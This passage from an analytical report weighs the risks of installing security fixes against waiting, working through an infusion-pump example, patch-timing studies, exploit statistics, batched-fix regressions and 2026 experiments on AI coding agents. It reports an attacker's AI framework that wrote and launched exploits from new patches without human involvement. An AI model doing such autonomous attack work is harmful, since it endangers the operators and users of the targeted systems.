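The hospital could also isolate the pumps from the network. Suppose this lowers `q` from 1% to 0.2% but causes 3 units of loss a month, because nurses have to type in settings that the pumps used to receive automatically. The hospital can compare all the options by adding the attack losses that remain under each one to the losses that the option itself causes.

| Option | Remaining attack loss over 30 days | Cost of the option | Total |
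|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Well-tested fix | 1 | 8.26 | 9.26 |
| Weaker fix | 4 | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| Isolate the pumps | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Isolating the pump is the best choice for the first month and also makes the fix less urgent. On an isolated pump, the well-tested fix would prevent only 1.8 units of harm but cause 8.26.

But isolation causes losses every month, whereas a bad fix mostly causes them once. If the monthly risk stays the same, the expected loss is 5 units a month with isolation, and 8.26 at the start and then 1 a month with the well-tested fix. The fix has the lower total after about two months. A short period therefore makes any fix look worse than it is, and a hospital that repeated the 30-day calculation every month could put off a good fix for years. Isolation is most useful if the manufacturer uses the extra time for testing and brings `s` down.

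### Choosing when to install

Most operators will install a fix eventually, so they also have to choose a date. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, described the choice with two curves. The expected cost of a bad patch falls over time, because other people install it and report its faults. The expected cost of an attack rises as more attackers learn about the flaw and get tools to exploit it. An administrator should patch at the earliest time when:

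```text
chance the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing
      ≤  chance of a breach × cost of recovering from the breach
```

Beattie and colleagues allowed that a bad patch could be more expensive than a breach, although security staff often assume the reverse. The paper's example is a patch that quietly corrupts files for a year before anyone notices.

Total risk is lowest when another day of waiting would add as much attack risk as it removes in patch risk. They also claimed that this happens where the curves cross, but it can happen on a different day. In the table below, the expected loss from installing the well-tested fix starts at 8.26 units and halves every ten days as other hospitals find its faults. The attack loss that the fix could have prevented grows by either 0.3 or 0.6 units a day. The lower rate adds up to the example's 9 units over 30 days.

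| Day of installation | Expected cost of a bad fix | Total with slow attacks (0.3 a day) | Total with fast attacks (0.6 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.26 | 8.26 | 8.26 |
| 4 | 6.26 | 7.46 | 8.66 |
| 8 | 4.74 | 7.14 | 9.54 |
| 12 | 3.60 | 7.20 | 10.80 |
| 16 | 2.72 | 7.52 | 12.32 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 10.03 | 19.03 |

With slow attacks, the curves cross on day 12 and the total is lowest around day 9, so following the crossing rule does little harm. With fast attacks, they cross on about day 8, but the best choice is to install immediately. Waiting for the crossing would raise the total from 8.26 to about 9.5 units.

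Beattie and colleagues examined 136 catalogued vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001 to find out how quickly faulty patches are discovered. Patches existed for 112 of them, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%. Half of the problems were discovered within 17.5 days of release, although one took 500 days. The replacement patches were hardly more reliable, as 3 of the 19 were also faulty.

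This rate may include more than regressions, because a vendor may revise a patch that merely left the flaw in place. The researchers also had to make some rough choices. They counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it caused no trouble for the first four, before Microsoft released a larger update that conflicted with it. When several vendors patched the same flaw, they recorded the vendor that had most recently revised its advice, which makes patches look less reliable than they were.

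Problems accumulated quickly at first and then more slowly, with bends in the curve at about 10 and 30 days. Beattie and colleagues recommended patching on one of those two days. They based this recommendation only on the data on bad patches because they could not find good data on the chance of a breach. They also acknowledged that, with only 20 bad patches in the sample, the bends could be due to chance.

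#### Waiting for other people to go first

If every hospital waited ten days to apply a fix, they would know no more about it on the tenth day than on the first, because none of them would have tried it. Beattie and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, but said they didn't expect that to happen.

Waiting for other users to expose a faulty fix can work for office software, which has millions of users with different habits. It works less well for safety-critical equipment, because a model of ventilator or protective relay may have only a few hundred owners. Those owners also have to use the equipment in a way that exposes the fault. A hundred hospitals could run faulty pump software for a month without trouble if none of them treated premature babies, and a neonatal ward would learn almost nothing from their experience.

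Many operators also delay fixes for reasons unrelated to choosing the best date. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days. An operator who waits that long because nobody had time to install the patch takes on the extra risk of attack and may not have checked whether anyone reported a fault in it.

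Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, built an economic model of an organisation that receives patches at random times and must balance keeping information secret against keeping systems available. In their simulations, a military organisation worried less about cost than a financial one, so it tended to patch its network equipment as soon as a patch arrived. Neither organisation did this for ordinary users' computers, because unscheduled updates to those cost too much.

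The simulations show why a single deadline can suit one organisation and not another. But the model excludes data corruption caused by patches, one of the most dangerous results of a bad fix in a hospital. After such a fix, a pump could calculate the wrong dose without leaking data or going offline.

Ioannidis and colleagues also summarise earlier work on how one organisation's choices affect others. August and Tunca found that software vendors could reward users for patching promptly, since an unpatched computer can endanger other people's. Similarly, a hospital that installs a fix early risks a regression, and later hospitals learn from the result, so too few will volunteer without a reward. In a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, with one vendor and one operator, total losses were lowest when the vendor released patches to match the operator's maintenance schedule. Coordinating schedules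 this way is difficult for a hospital or a power company that buys equipment from dozens of manufacturers.

### Faults too rare to be worth fixing

A 1% chance of harm in a month would be very high for most ordinary bugs. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), IBM researcher Edward Adams studied how often software faults trouble a typical user, using service records from nine IBM products with many thousands of years of combined running time. About a third of the faults were so rare that one user would expect to meet a given fault only once in 5,000 years. About 2% would each cause a failure at least once every five years, and these caused most of the trouble that users noticed.

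Adams asked whether users should install fixes for faults they had never encountered, a practice IBM called preventive service. Every fix takes work to install and can introduce a fault of its own. He concluded that for most faults, a user gains too little from preventive service to justify the work and risk, and would do better to wait until the fault appears. The exceptions are the few faults that occur often, which users tend to report early in a product's life.

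The rule gives the same result. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years has about a 0.0016% chance (`q`) of appearing in any 30 days. With the other inputs for the well-tested fix unchanged, the benefit of fixing it is about 0.015 units, well below the 8.26 needed to justify the fix. For a fault that occurs once in five years, `q` is about 1.6% and the benefit is nearly 15 units. The break-even point is a fault that occurs once in about nine years.

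The number of pumps in use does not change whether the fix is worth its risk for each pump. A manufacturer with 10,000 pumps in use may consider the fault more urgent, because a fault that occurs once every 5,000 years on each pump would be reported about twice a year. But the fix would also go onto all 10,000 pumps, which multiplies its regressions as well as its benefits.

A larger `D` does change the answer. If the rare fault killed a patient and a death counted as 1,000,000 units, the benefit of fixing it would be about 15 units per pump, and the fix would be worthwhile as long as the worst regressions were much less severe. Adams's argument is therefore weaker for safety-critical systems, even those nobody is attacking, than for the business computers he studied.

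#### Where an attacker breaks the argument

Adams could use past failures to predict future ones because users triggered the faults he studied by accident. For most of those faults, a user was extremely unlikely to hit the right combination of inputs. An attacker looks for that combination and supplies it deliberately. The mruby flaw described earlier needed a particular kind of assignment with exactly 13 arguments. A programmer might never write one, but someone who knows about the flaw can write it in a minute and then use it on every system within reach.

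For a security flaw, `q` therefore depends on whether an attacker knows about the flaw, can reach the device and has a reason to attack it, and has little to do with how often the fault occurs in normal use. Publishing a fix can also raise `q` for everyone who has not installed it. Following Adams's suggestion to wait for a fault to appear before fixing it would leave a security flaw unfixed until someone attacks.

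His argument still applies to bugs that no attacker can use. It also applies fairly well to flaws in equipment that an attacker can't reach, although an operator should check carefully that the equipment is unreachable before relying on the argument.

### Estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each catalogued vulnerability in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024), which suits decisions about that period. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. It scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others, up from 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

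The company helped create EPSS and sells support for it. It also says in its announcement that the new scores match observed exploitation rates more closely, but the only performance figure it gives is for ranking. The rule also needs good calibration, because a model could rank every flaw correctly and still give probabilities that were all ten times too high.

An EPSS score is the chance that someone will exploit the flaw somewhere. To get `q`, the operator has to multiply it by the chance that an attack will reach its own equipment and do harm there:

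```text
q = chance of exploitation anywhere × chance that it harms these pumps
  = 20% × 5%  =  1%      (pumps on the hospital network)
  = 20% × 1%  =  0.2%    (isolated pumps)
```

These are the values of `q` from the worked example. The 20% could come from EPSS, but the 5% and 1% depend on the hospital's own network. A hospital that used the 20% score directly would calculate a benefit of 180 units for the well-tested fix and rush to install it.

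#### Lists of exploited flaws

Lists of flaws that attackers have already used provide a check on the scores. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, equivalent to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Attackers had used 23% of the 495 on or before the day of publication, before defenders had a chance to act. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

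These figures also give a rough starting value of `q` for a new flaw. If 495 is 1.4% of the total, software makers and researchers published about 35,000 vulnerabilities in those six months. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. With a `q` of 0.6%, the benefit of the well-tested fix would be 5.4 units, which is less than its cost even before allowing for the chance that the attack never reaches the hospital. The hospital would therefore need some reason to think the flaw was more dangerous than average to justify installing the example fix in the first month.

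Discovery by AI does not seem to be such a reason. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities (1.3%) attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

The lists are incomplete, though. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers, and it saw them exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on its list. CISA's list included only 12 of those 61. The lists may be even less complete for medical and industrial equipment, where tampering can be hard to detect. Few hospitals could tell whether someone had tampered with an infusion pump, for example. By contrast, a third of VulnCheck's entries were for software that runs websites, which is easy to attack and monitor.

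Counts of exploited flaws also differ widely. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, refers to evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in that period, while the larger figure seems to include flaws of any age that attackers were still using. The larger figure is more relevant to an operator with old, unpatched equipment, which is exposed to attacks on old flaws.

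#### How AI changes the estimate

Attackers have started to use AI to turn fixes into attacks. In November 2026, Google described an AI framework its researchers had found on an attacker's exposed server. The framework examined newly released patches for popular web applications, worked out what they repaired, then wrote and launched attacks without human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google had not seen this degree of automation before. Data on the victims suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so this is not evidence of attacks on medical devices or power grids.

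Operators should expect less time between a fix and the first attack. Greig reports that when a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public in February, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. All six would have had time to attack an operator who followed the 2002 advice to wait 10 days before patching.

The evidence for a general speed-up in attacks is mixed. Garrity reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed between 2024 and the first half of 2026, even though the number published rose sharply. But those data end in June, and Markovic reports that Google found the monthly number of exploits nearly doubled between January and August. For equipment exposed to the internet, it would be sensible to assume fast attacks and install fixes early. For a pump with no route to the internet, the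 new frameworks change `q` much less, because an attacker still has to get into the hospital's network first.

CISA's June directive handles the same uncertainty without requiring anyone to state a probability. Its questions about internet exposure, known attacks and automation stand in for `q`, and its question about the attacker's control roughly stands in for `D`. The directive doesn't account for what a failed patch could do, so it has no counterpart to the right side of the rule.

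### Objections to the rule

Many people object to weighing lives against money. If a bad fix could kill a patient, it seems wrong to compare that death with staff hours.

Sometimes the operator can avoid the comparison because the same harm appears on both sides. Abbott expected its 2017 pacemaker update to disable 0.003% of devices, and an attacker who exploited the flaws might also have disabled a device. If both outcomes are equally bad, `D` and `H` cancel out. The update is then worthwhile for a patient whose chance of such an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life is more than about 1 in 33,000, assuming the update works and ignoring less serious failures. The true threshold is probably lower, because a doctor is in the room when an update fails but may be far away during an attack.

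In other cases the comparison is unavoidable, and refusing to make it openly only hides it. A hospital that postpones a fix to save on overtime has already put a value on the risk to its patients. Governments make similar comparisons when they decide which dangerous road junctions to rebuild.

The objection is stronger when a fix helps some people and harms others. Every patient benefits from closing the flaw in the pump, but the bad guard harms only those who need a rate below 1 ml per hour. Adding up the harm could justify a fix that is good for most patients and terrible for premature babies. The hospital can prevent this by setting limits before it uses the rule, for example by refusing any fix that the manufacturer has not checked at neonatal doses.

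#### Invented probabilities

Another fair objection is that nobody knows `s` to a tenth of a percentage point. Writing 0.7% makes a guess look like a measurement, and a manager who wants to avoid an update can easily pick a value of `q` that justifies delay.

But the operator doesn't need exact values, because it can work from the break-even points. It may be impossible to tell whether `q` is 1% or 1.5%, but much easier to tell whether it is above 3.9%, the level at which the weaker fix would become worthwhile. If the hospital thinks that `q` is between 0.5% and 2%, the benefit of the well-tested fix is between 4.5 and 18 units. If `s` is between 0.3% and 1.5%, the cost is between about 4.3 and 16.3. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the calculation can't settle whether to apply that fix, and the hospital should look for a mitigation or more test results. The weaker fix wouldn't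 be worthwhile even under generous assumptions. With an `e` of 0.8, a `q` of 2% and an `s` of 1.5%, its benefit would be 16 units and its cost 18.6.

Some methods use categories instead of probabilities. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates work on vulnerabilities, developed one called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Categories are quicker to use, and people may agree on them more easily. But setting the boundaries between categories still involves judgements about probability, and those judgements are harder to challenge than a number. With any method, an operator can make manipulation harder by recording its estimates and reasons before it decides, then comparing them with what happened.

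#### Worst cases that dominate

A very small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose the well-tested fix has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000,000 units of harm. This adds 10 units of expected harm, which raises the total against the fix to 18.26, and the hospital should now reject it. But if there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack might cause an equally large disaster, the fix prevents another 9 units of expected harm and its benefit rises to 18. The decision now depends on how two tiny probabilities compare, and no hospital has the data to estimate either.

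People often consider the worst case of installing a fix or the worst case of waiting, but not both. An engineer who imagines a bad update stopping every pump will want to wait, while a security officer who imagines an attacker doing the same will want to install the fix tonight. A risk assessment has to include both possibilities, even if this makes the answer less clear.

Planning for the worst case works well when a safe option is easy to carry out. Airbus did not need to know how likely L104 was to overload an aircraft's structure, because returning to the earlier software was quick. When both installing and waiting could end in disaster, an operator can do more good by limiting the harm from each than by refining its estimates of them. A hospital that keeps spare pumps on the old software, disconnected from the network, can keep treating patients after either a bad update or an attack.

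## What changes when thousands of fixes are applied together

The decision rule covers one fix at a time, but Microsoft's recent monthly releases have contained around a thousand. Suppose an operator installs 1,000 fixes, and each has the same 0.7% chance of causing a serious regression as the well-tested pump fix. Suppose also that the fixes are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the chance of another.

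```text
expected serious regressions  =  1,000 × 0.007       =  7
chance of none at all         =  (1 - 0.007)^1,000   =  about 0.09%
```

The number of serious regressions would be between 3 and 11 about nine times in ten, so the operator should expect something important to break.

This alone is no reason to reject the fixes, because their benefits add up too. With the invented numbers from the pump example, the totals over 30 days are:

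| | Leave 1,000 flaws alone | Install 1,000 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful attacks | 10 | 1 |
| Expected serious regressions | 0 | 7 |
| Expected minor regressions | 0 | 63 |
| Expected loss, in units | 10,000 | 9,260 |

The totals for 1,000 fixes are 1,000 times the earlier totals for one fix (10 and 9.26). A fix worth installing on its own is still worth installing alongside 999 independent ones, even though at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly cause a serious regression.

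However, real fixes are not fully independent. They can interfere with each other or share a mistake, and a large number of them can overwhelm both reviewers and the people who repair the damage. Each of these problems can make an otherwise worthwhile fix not worth installing.

### Fixes that interfere with each other

Suppose two developers repair the infusion pump at the same time, both starting from the old code.

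```python
# Fix A: store the rate in tenths of a ml, to stop rounding errors
rate = round(ml_per_h * 10)

# Fix B: warn the nurse if the rate is above 500 ml per hour
if rate > 500:
    sound_alarm()
```

The first developer updates every existing line that reads the rate, and the fix passes its tests. The second developer's alarm works on the old code. But with both fixes installed, the alarm sounds at any rate above 50 ml per hour, because the pump now stores 50 as 500. The fixes change different lines, so the version-control software would combine them without warning.

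A release of 100 fixes contains 4,950 pairs that could conflict like this, and a release of 1,000 contains 499,500 (1,000 × 999 / 2). If one pair in 100,000 caused a serious regression, we would expect 0.05 such conflicts in the smaller release and about 5 in the larger one. Those 5 would raise the rate of serious regressions from 0.7% to about 1.2% per fix, well above the 0.77% at which the well-tested fix stops being worthwhile.

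Most pairs of fixes are harmless because they affect unrelated parts of a program. Engineers don't have to test every pair, since a test of the finished release runs all the fixes together. That test would expose the faulty alarm if somebody tried a rate of 60. But a customer who installs only some of the fixes may have a combination that nobody has tested. Microsoft partly avoids this problem by making its monthly Windows updates cumulative, so each one includes the earlier ones.

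The benefits of fixes can overlap as well. The table above counts ten attacks as ten separate losses, which makes sense if the flaws are in different systems. If all 1,000 flaws were in one pump, an attacker would need only one of them. Fixes that worked 90% of the time would leave about 100 flaws open. If each of those had a 1% chance of being attacked, the chance of at least one attack would still be 63%.

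### Changes built on earlier changes

An AI agent that maintains a product often writes fixes on top of its own earlier work. Four experiments published in 2026 tested whether this makes later changes more likely to fail. All four used the histories of real open-source projects to compare an agent working from the developers' code with one working from code it had already changed.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents 20 requests in a row, each in a new conversation, and never told them whether an earlier change had failed. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) used only bug fixes that affected overlapping code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used much larger tasks, averaging 570 lines of code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used sequences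 of three small changes.

| Source | Tasks | Models | Starting from correct code | Building on the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | 280 chains of 20 requests | 10 | 95% of single requests completed | 51% of whole chains completed |
| Jin and colleagues | 100 chains, 304 bugs | 7 | 58.9% of bugs fixed | 36.5% of bugs fixed |
| Deng and colleagues | 98 large tasks in 7 projects | 12 | Score above 80% | Score of 38% at best |
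| Pan and colleagues | 100 sequences of 3 changes | 2, in 5 coding systems | Reference level | 5.6 percentage points lower |

Much of the fall from 95% to 51% comes from repeating a small risk many times. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete 20 independent requests without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95^20). In the experiment, agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking anything at any point. The 51% also includes chains in which an agent made a mistake but repaired it by the end.

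Regressions were the most common type of first failure in a chain. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model classify 4,787 failed requests, and it labelled 44% of first failures and 28% of all failures as regressions. Rerunning the doubtful cases with a second model raised the shares to 48% and 31%. These labels are rough. In an earlier comparison, two models chose the same label only 55% of the time, and in this one the second model attributed about a sixth of the failures to the hidden tests instead of the agent.

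Usually, the agent had broken something it had built itself. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a Python function) that it had added in an earlier conversation. It checked the project's history, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It then redesigned them and broke two of the tests for its own work.

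Better memory does not seem to be enough to prevent this. When Jin and colleagues let the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next, it fixed 36.9% of bugs instead of 36.5%. In one of their examples, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. A later fix had to change two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

#### Hidden faults or poor code

The evidence suggests that agents do worse on their own code mainly because it contains unnoticed faults, rather than because it is badly organised. Pan and colleagues ran 1,996 later tasks from both starting points. When they required all the earlier tests to pass as well, the gap grew from 5.6 to 14.0 percentage points. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting programs were already failing earlier tests. When the starting program passed them all and the next task was not already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on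 their own code, although the 95% confidence interval (-0.5 to 6.1) includes no difference.

Cuadron and Gupta found much the same. When the existing code had passed every check, agents did almost as well on their own code as on human developers' code, with a gap of less than four points for every model. After a single undetected mistake, the next request failed nearly three times as often. Part of that increase came from harder requests, but when the researchers reran the same requests on the developers' code for three models, the agents failed 9 to 19 points less often.

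The studies disagree more about the size of the effect. Jin's agents lost 22 points on average and Pan's lost fewer than 6. One likely reason is that Jin's team deliberately chose fixes that affected the same code, whereas 55 of Pan's 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. The smaller figure may be more realistic for a vendor repairing a thousand flaws across many products, but I would expect a loss closer to the larger figure when a vendor repairs the same component repeatedly.

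The steep fall that Deng and colleagues report depends partly on their scoring. Half of it is what they call precision:

```text
precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)
```

An average task had 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,218 tests of existing behaviour. An agent that fixed all 17 but broke 100 with one mistake in shared code would have a precision of about 15%. That low score is a reasonable sign of damage, but not of 100 separate mistakes. The study's models also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are considerably better. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, completed 39% of chains and broke a passing test in 42% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67% of chains and broke a passing test in 23% of attempts.

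### The same mistake in many products

In a common-mode failure, the same fault affects many units, or several backup systems, for one shared reason. The two elevator aileron computers on an Airbus A320 were exposed to this kind of failure when both ran software version L104. AI could create the same exposure across products from different companies if they all use one model to write their fixes.

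Correlated mistakes can make the worst month far worse without changing the average number of regressions. Suppose a model applies 1,000 fixes a month, and each month there is a 1% chance that it misunderstands how a widely used library works, causing serious regressions in 70% of that month's fixes. The average is 7 serious regressions a month, the same as if each fix independently had a 0.7% chance of causing one. But they all occur in about one month out of 100, when 700 fixes fail together. The chance of two years without a failure would be 79%, so a clean record over that time would be little reassurance.

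The harm from a serious regression (`H` in the decision rule) would probably also be much greater than when failures happen one at a time. For example, a hospital that buys pumps from two manufacturers as a precaution would have no working pumps if both manufacturers installed the same faulty fix.

AI models tend to fail on the same tasks. All ten models failed 16% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains of each kind would have been less than one among the 280. Stronger models mostly completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus some others, so switching to a second company's model may provide less protection than an operator hopes.

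This doesn't show that the models made the same mistake, because some tasks are just hard. 1Password's study is more direct evidence, since 248 patches from two companies' models repeated the Linux maintainers' off-by-one error. But all of those patches were attempts to repair a single flaw. None of these studies measured how often a model repeats a mistake across different products, which an operator would need to know to estimate this risk.

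### When review can't keep up

Suppose a manufacturer has five reviewers who each work 160 hours a month and need two hours to check a fix properly. Together they can check 400 fixes a month. If AI produces 1,000 in a month, the reviewers can leave 600 waiting or spend 48 minutes on each of the 1,000.

Hurried review can make fixes not worth applying. If 2% of unreviewed fixes contain a serious regression and careful reviewers catch 65% of those, 0.7% of fixes still contain one after review. If hurried reviewers catch 60%, the rate rises to 0.8%, which is enough to make the well-tested pump fix do more harm than good on average.

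Cuadron and Gupta found that AI agents were bad at reviewing code changes, which weakens the case for having another agent review the fixes. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished changes, half of them correct and half wrong. On average they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models approved 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. OpenAI's models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta think undetected mistakes like these are a likely reason that human verification is still the bottleneck in AI-written software.

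Running good tests helped much more. When the researchers told an agent only that its change had failed verification and let it try once more, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. But the agent had to guess what was wrong, and the extra attempt increased the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. For the two models studied in most detail, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that its change had failed.

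Such a check typically took 16 or 17 seconds and used about a tenth of a cent of computing. Rare false alarms did little harm, as wrongly rejecting one correct change in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points. Writing the tests is harder, because the experiment took them from the developers' own later work, which a manufacturer repairing a new flaw doesn't have.

### What the September 2026 Windows update broke

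Microsoft released its September update for Windows 11 on 8 September. Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5124008 (OS Builds 26200.9445 and 26100.9445)* (2026) lists six faults that users might see after installing it.

| Fault | Added to Microsoft's list | Repair available |
|---|---|---|
| Linux virtual machines lose access to shared folders | 11 September | 14 September |
| Some USB audio devices fail or go silent | 12 September | 14 September, in part |
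| Remote Desktop Services stop responding | 12 September | 14 September |
| File History backups stop working | 19 September | 22 September |
| Some computers lose their trusted link to a company network, so users can't sign in | No date given | An update that Microsoft listed as the solution on 7 October |
| Black screen after signing in | No date given | 13 October |

Microsoft issued the emergency fix on 14 September, six days after the release and only two or three days after listing the faults it repaired. That is fast for a company with so many different customers, but six days would be a very long time for a life-support system to wait for a fix.

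The sign-in fault shows how an update can interact with a customer's own settings. Some organisations had turned on a security feature called Machine Identity Isolation, but Windows did not enforce it until the September update. The feature works only on networks whose servers meet a recent Windows Server standard, so computers on older networks could lose their trusted link. Microsoft's solution was to disable the feature completely. A test on a fresh installation would probably have missed the fault, because nobody would have turned the feature on.

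#### Why there is no regression rate

Neither the six faults nor the 974 fixes in the release is the right number for calculating the share of fixes that caused faults, so the result of dividing them, about 0.6%, is not a valid estimate. The 974 figure comes from Harper (2026), who wrote in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* that the fixes "broke some stuff".

The September security fixes may not have caused all six faults on Microsoft's list. Microsoft traces the black screen to a preview update from August, and the sign-in fault came from enabling a feature. Thurrott's *Microsoft Releases September 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026) reports that the release also contained ordinary new features, including a taskbar that users can move and resize. Microsoft's list also leaves out a fault in Always On VPN, which connects remote workers to their company's network.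 The forum post *New Update Windows 11 September 2026 Patch Tuesday (KB5124008, KB5122880)* (2026) describes that fault.

The 974 figure is a count of vulnerabilities, not code changes, and it probably covers products other than Windows. It also excludes changes unrelated to security. Calculating a real rate would require Microsoft to publish the number of separate code changes and identify which one caused each fault.

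Faults continued in later months. According to KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash*, the November hotpatch for Windows Server 2025 could crash a server when certain network routes expired. A hotpatch changes running software, so the server doesn't need to restart. Microsoft released an emergency repair on 25 November, and Windows Forum's *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 0x139 Crashes Without a Restart* (2026) describes that repair as a hotpatch too. A server could have run the faulty version normally until a route expired, so an administrator who checked it only right after installation might have seen nothing wrong.

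### Finding the bad fix and undoing it

If a release of 1,000 fixes breaks something, engineers can find the culprit by repeatedly halving the list of suspects:

1. Install 500 of the fixes on a test machine and see whether the fault appears.
2. If it does, the bad fix is among those 500. If it doesn't, the bad fix is among the others.
3. Split the remaining suspects in half and test again.

Ten tests are enough to find one faulty fix among 1,000, because each test halves the number of candidates. But the method works only if engineers can install the fixes separately, and a later fix often depends on an earlier one. It also works only if a single fix causes the fault. The pump's false alarm occurs only when two fixes are installed together, so if they land in different halves, neither half will reproduce it.

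Intermittent faults make the search much slower. If a server crashes about once a week, engineers would need to run each test for three weeks without a crash to be 95% sure that the bad fix was absent. Ten tests could take more than half a year. The seven serious regressions expected in a release of 1,000 fixes could each need a separate search, perhaps by the same few people.

Meanwhile, the operator has to decide whether to remove the whole release, which would reopen every flaw it closed. In the pump example, each fix prevents 9 units of harm over 30 days, or 0.3 a day. Removing 1,000 fixes therefore allows 300 more units of harm a day, and after a little over three days the total equals the harm from one serious regression. Microsoft's tool for undoing a single Windows change avoids this harm if engineers already know which change to undo and the tool covers it. But an operator might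 need several such rollbacks at once, and undoing one fix can break another that relied on it.

### The risk of going slowly

Reviewing every fix carefully also carries a risk, because the flaws stay open while the fixes wait. Lojo (2026) warns in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* that AI could find vulnerabilities faster than IT teams can patch them in 2027.

Skipping review raises a pump fix's chance of causing a serious regression from 0.7% to 2%, which adds 13 units of expected harm. Each month of waiting for review adds 9 units from attacks that the fix would have prevented, so review is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 43 days (13 / 9 × 30). At the manufacturer with five reviewers, 1,000 fixes join the queue each month and 400 leave it. After one month the queue reaches 600, and a new fix at the back will wait 45 days.

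By these numbers, the manufacturer would soon do less harm by releasing some fixes without full review than by holding every fix until it is reviewed. It should have reviewers focus on the fixes that could do the most damage, such as those that affect dosing, and rely on automatic tests for changes like a spelling correction on the settings page. Hospitals may be able to mitigate dangerous flaws whose fixes have to wait. The calculation would change if serious regressions could kill patients and attacks could not.

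Small, frequent releases are another way to go faster, though they don't by themselves reduce the total number of bad fixes. If the manufacturer divides 1,000 independent fixes into 100 releases of ten, it should still expect seven serious regressions, but about 93 of the releases will have none. When a release does go wrong, engineers have ten fixes to search instead of 1,000 and can find the bad one in four tests instead of ten, a modest saving. More importantly, rolling back the release reopens at most ten flaws, and the developers probably still remember what they changed.

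Frequent small releases suit a website better than an infusion pump. If a technician has to update every pump in person, 100 releases mean 100 visits to each pump, and the manufacturer may have to validate the complete system each time. A hospital would reasonably prefer a few larger releases for its pumps, with urgent fixes sent separately.

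## Testing a fix and releasing it in stages

A manufacturer can lower the chance of a serious regression by testing a fix before release, and a hospital can limit the harm by installing it on a few pumps first. A fix can pass several tests and still be dangerous, because each kind of test detects different mistakes. The table lists the main checks, roughly in the order a manufacturer might run them. The last column applies them to the infusion pump's bad guard, which stopped the crash at a rate of 0 but also rejected 0.5 ml per hour.

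| Check | Good at catching | Often misses | Would it catch the bad guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Damage to well-known functions | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for | Only if a test uses a rate between 0 and 1 |
| Impact analysis | Damage far from the changed line | Links that appear only while the program runs | No, it only selects tests |
| Several crashing inputs | Fixes that block one route to a flaw | Valid inputs that stop working | No |
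| Comparison of old and new behaviour | Changed results on valid inputs | Inputs that nobody tried | Yes, if it tries 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | New crashes and memory errors | Wrong answers without a crash | Probably not |
| Formal proof | Forbidden changes, on every input | Changes that the proof's rules allow | It depends on the rules |
| Tests on real hardware | Timing, power and installation faults | Rare conditions | Only if someone sets that rate |
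| Independent review | Misunderstandings of what the equipment is for | Mistakes that the reviewer shares | Yes, if the reviewer knows neonatal doses |

### Existing tests and impact analysis

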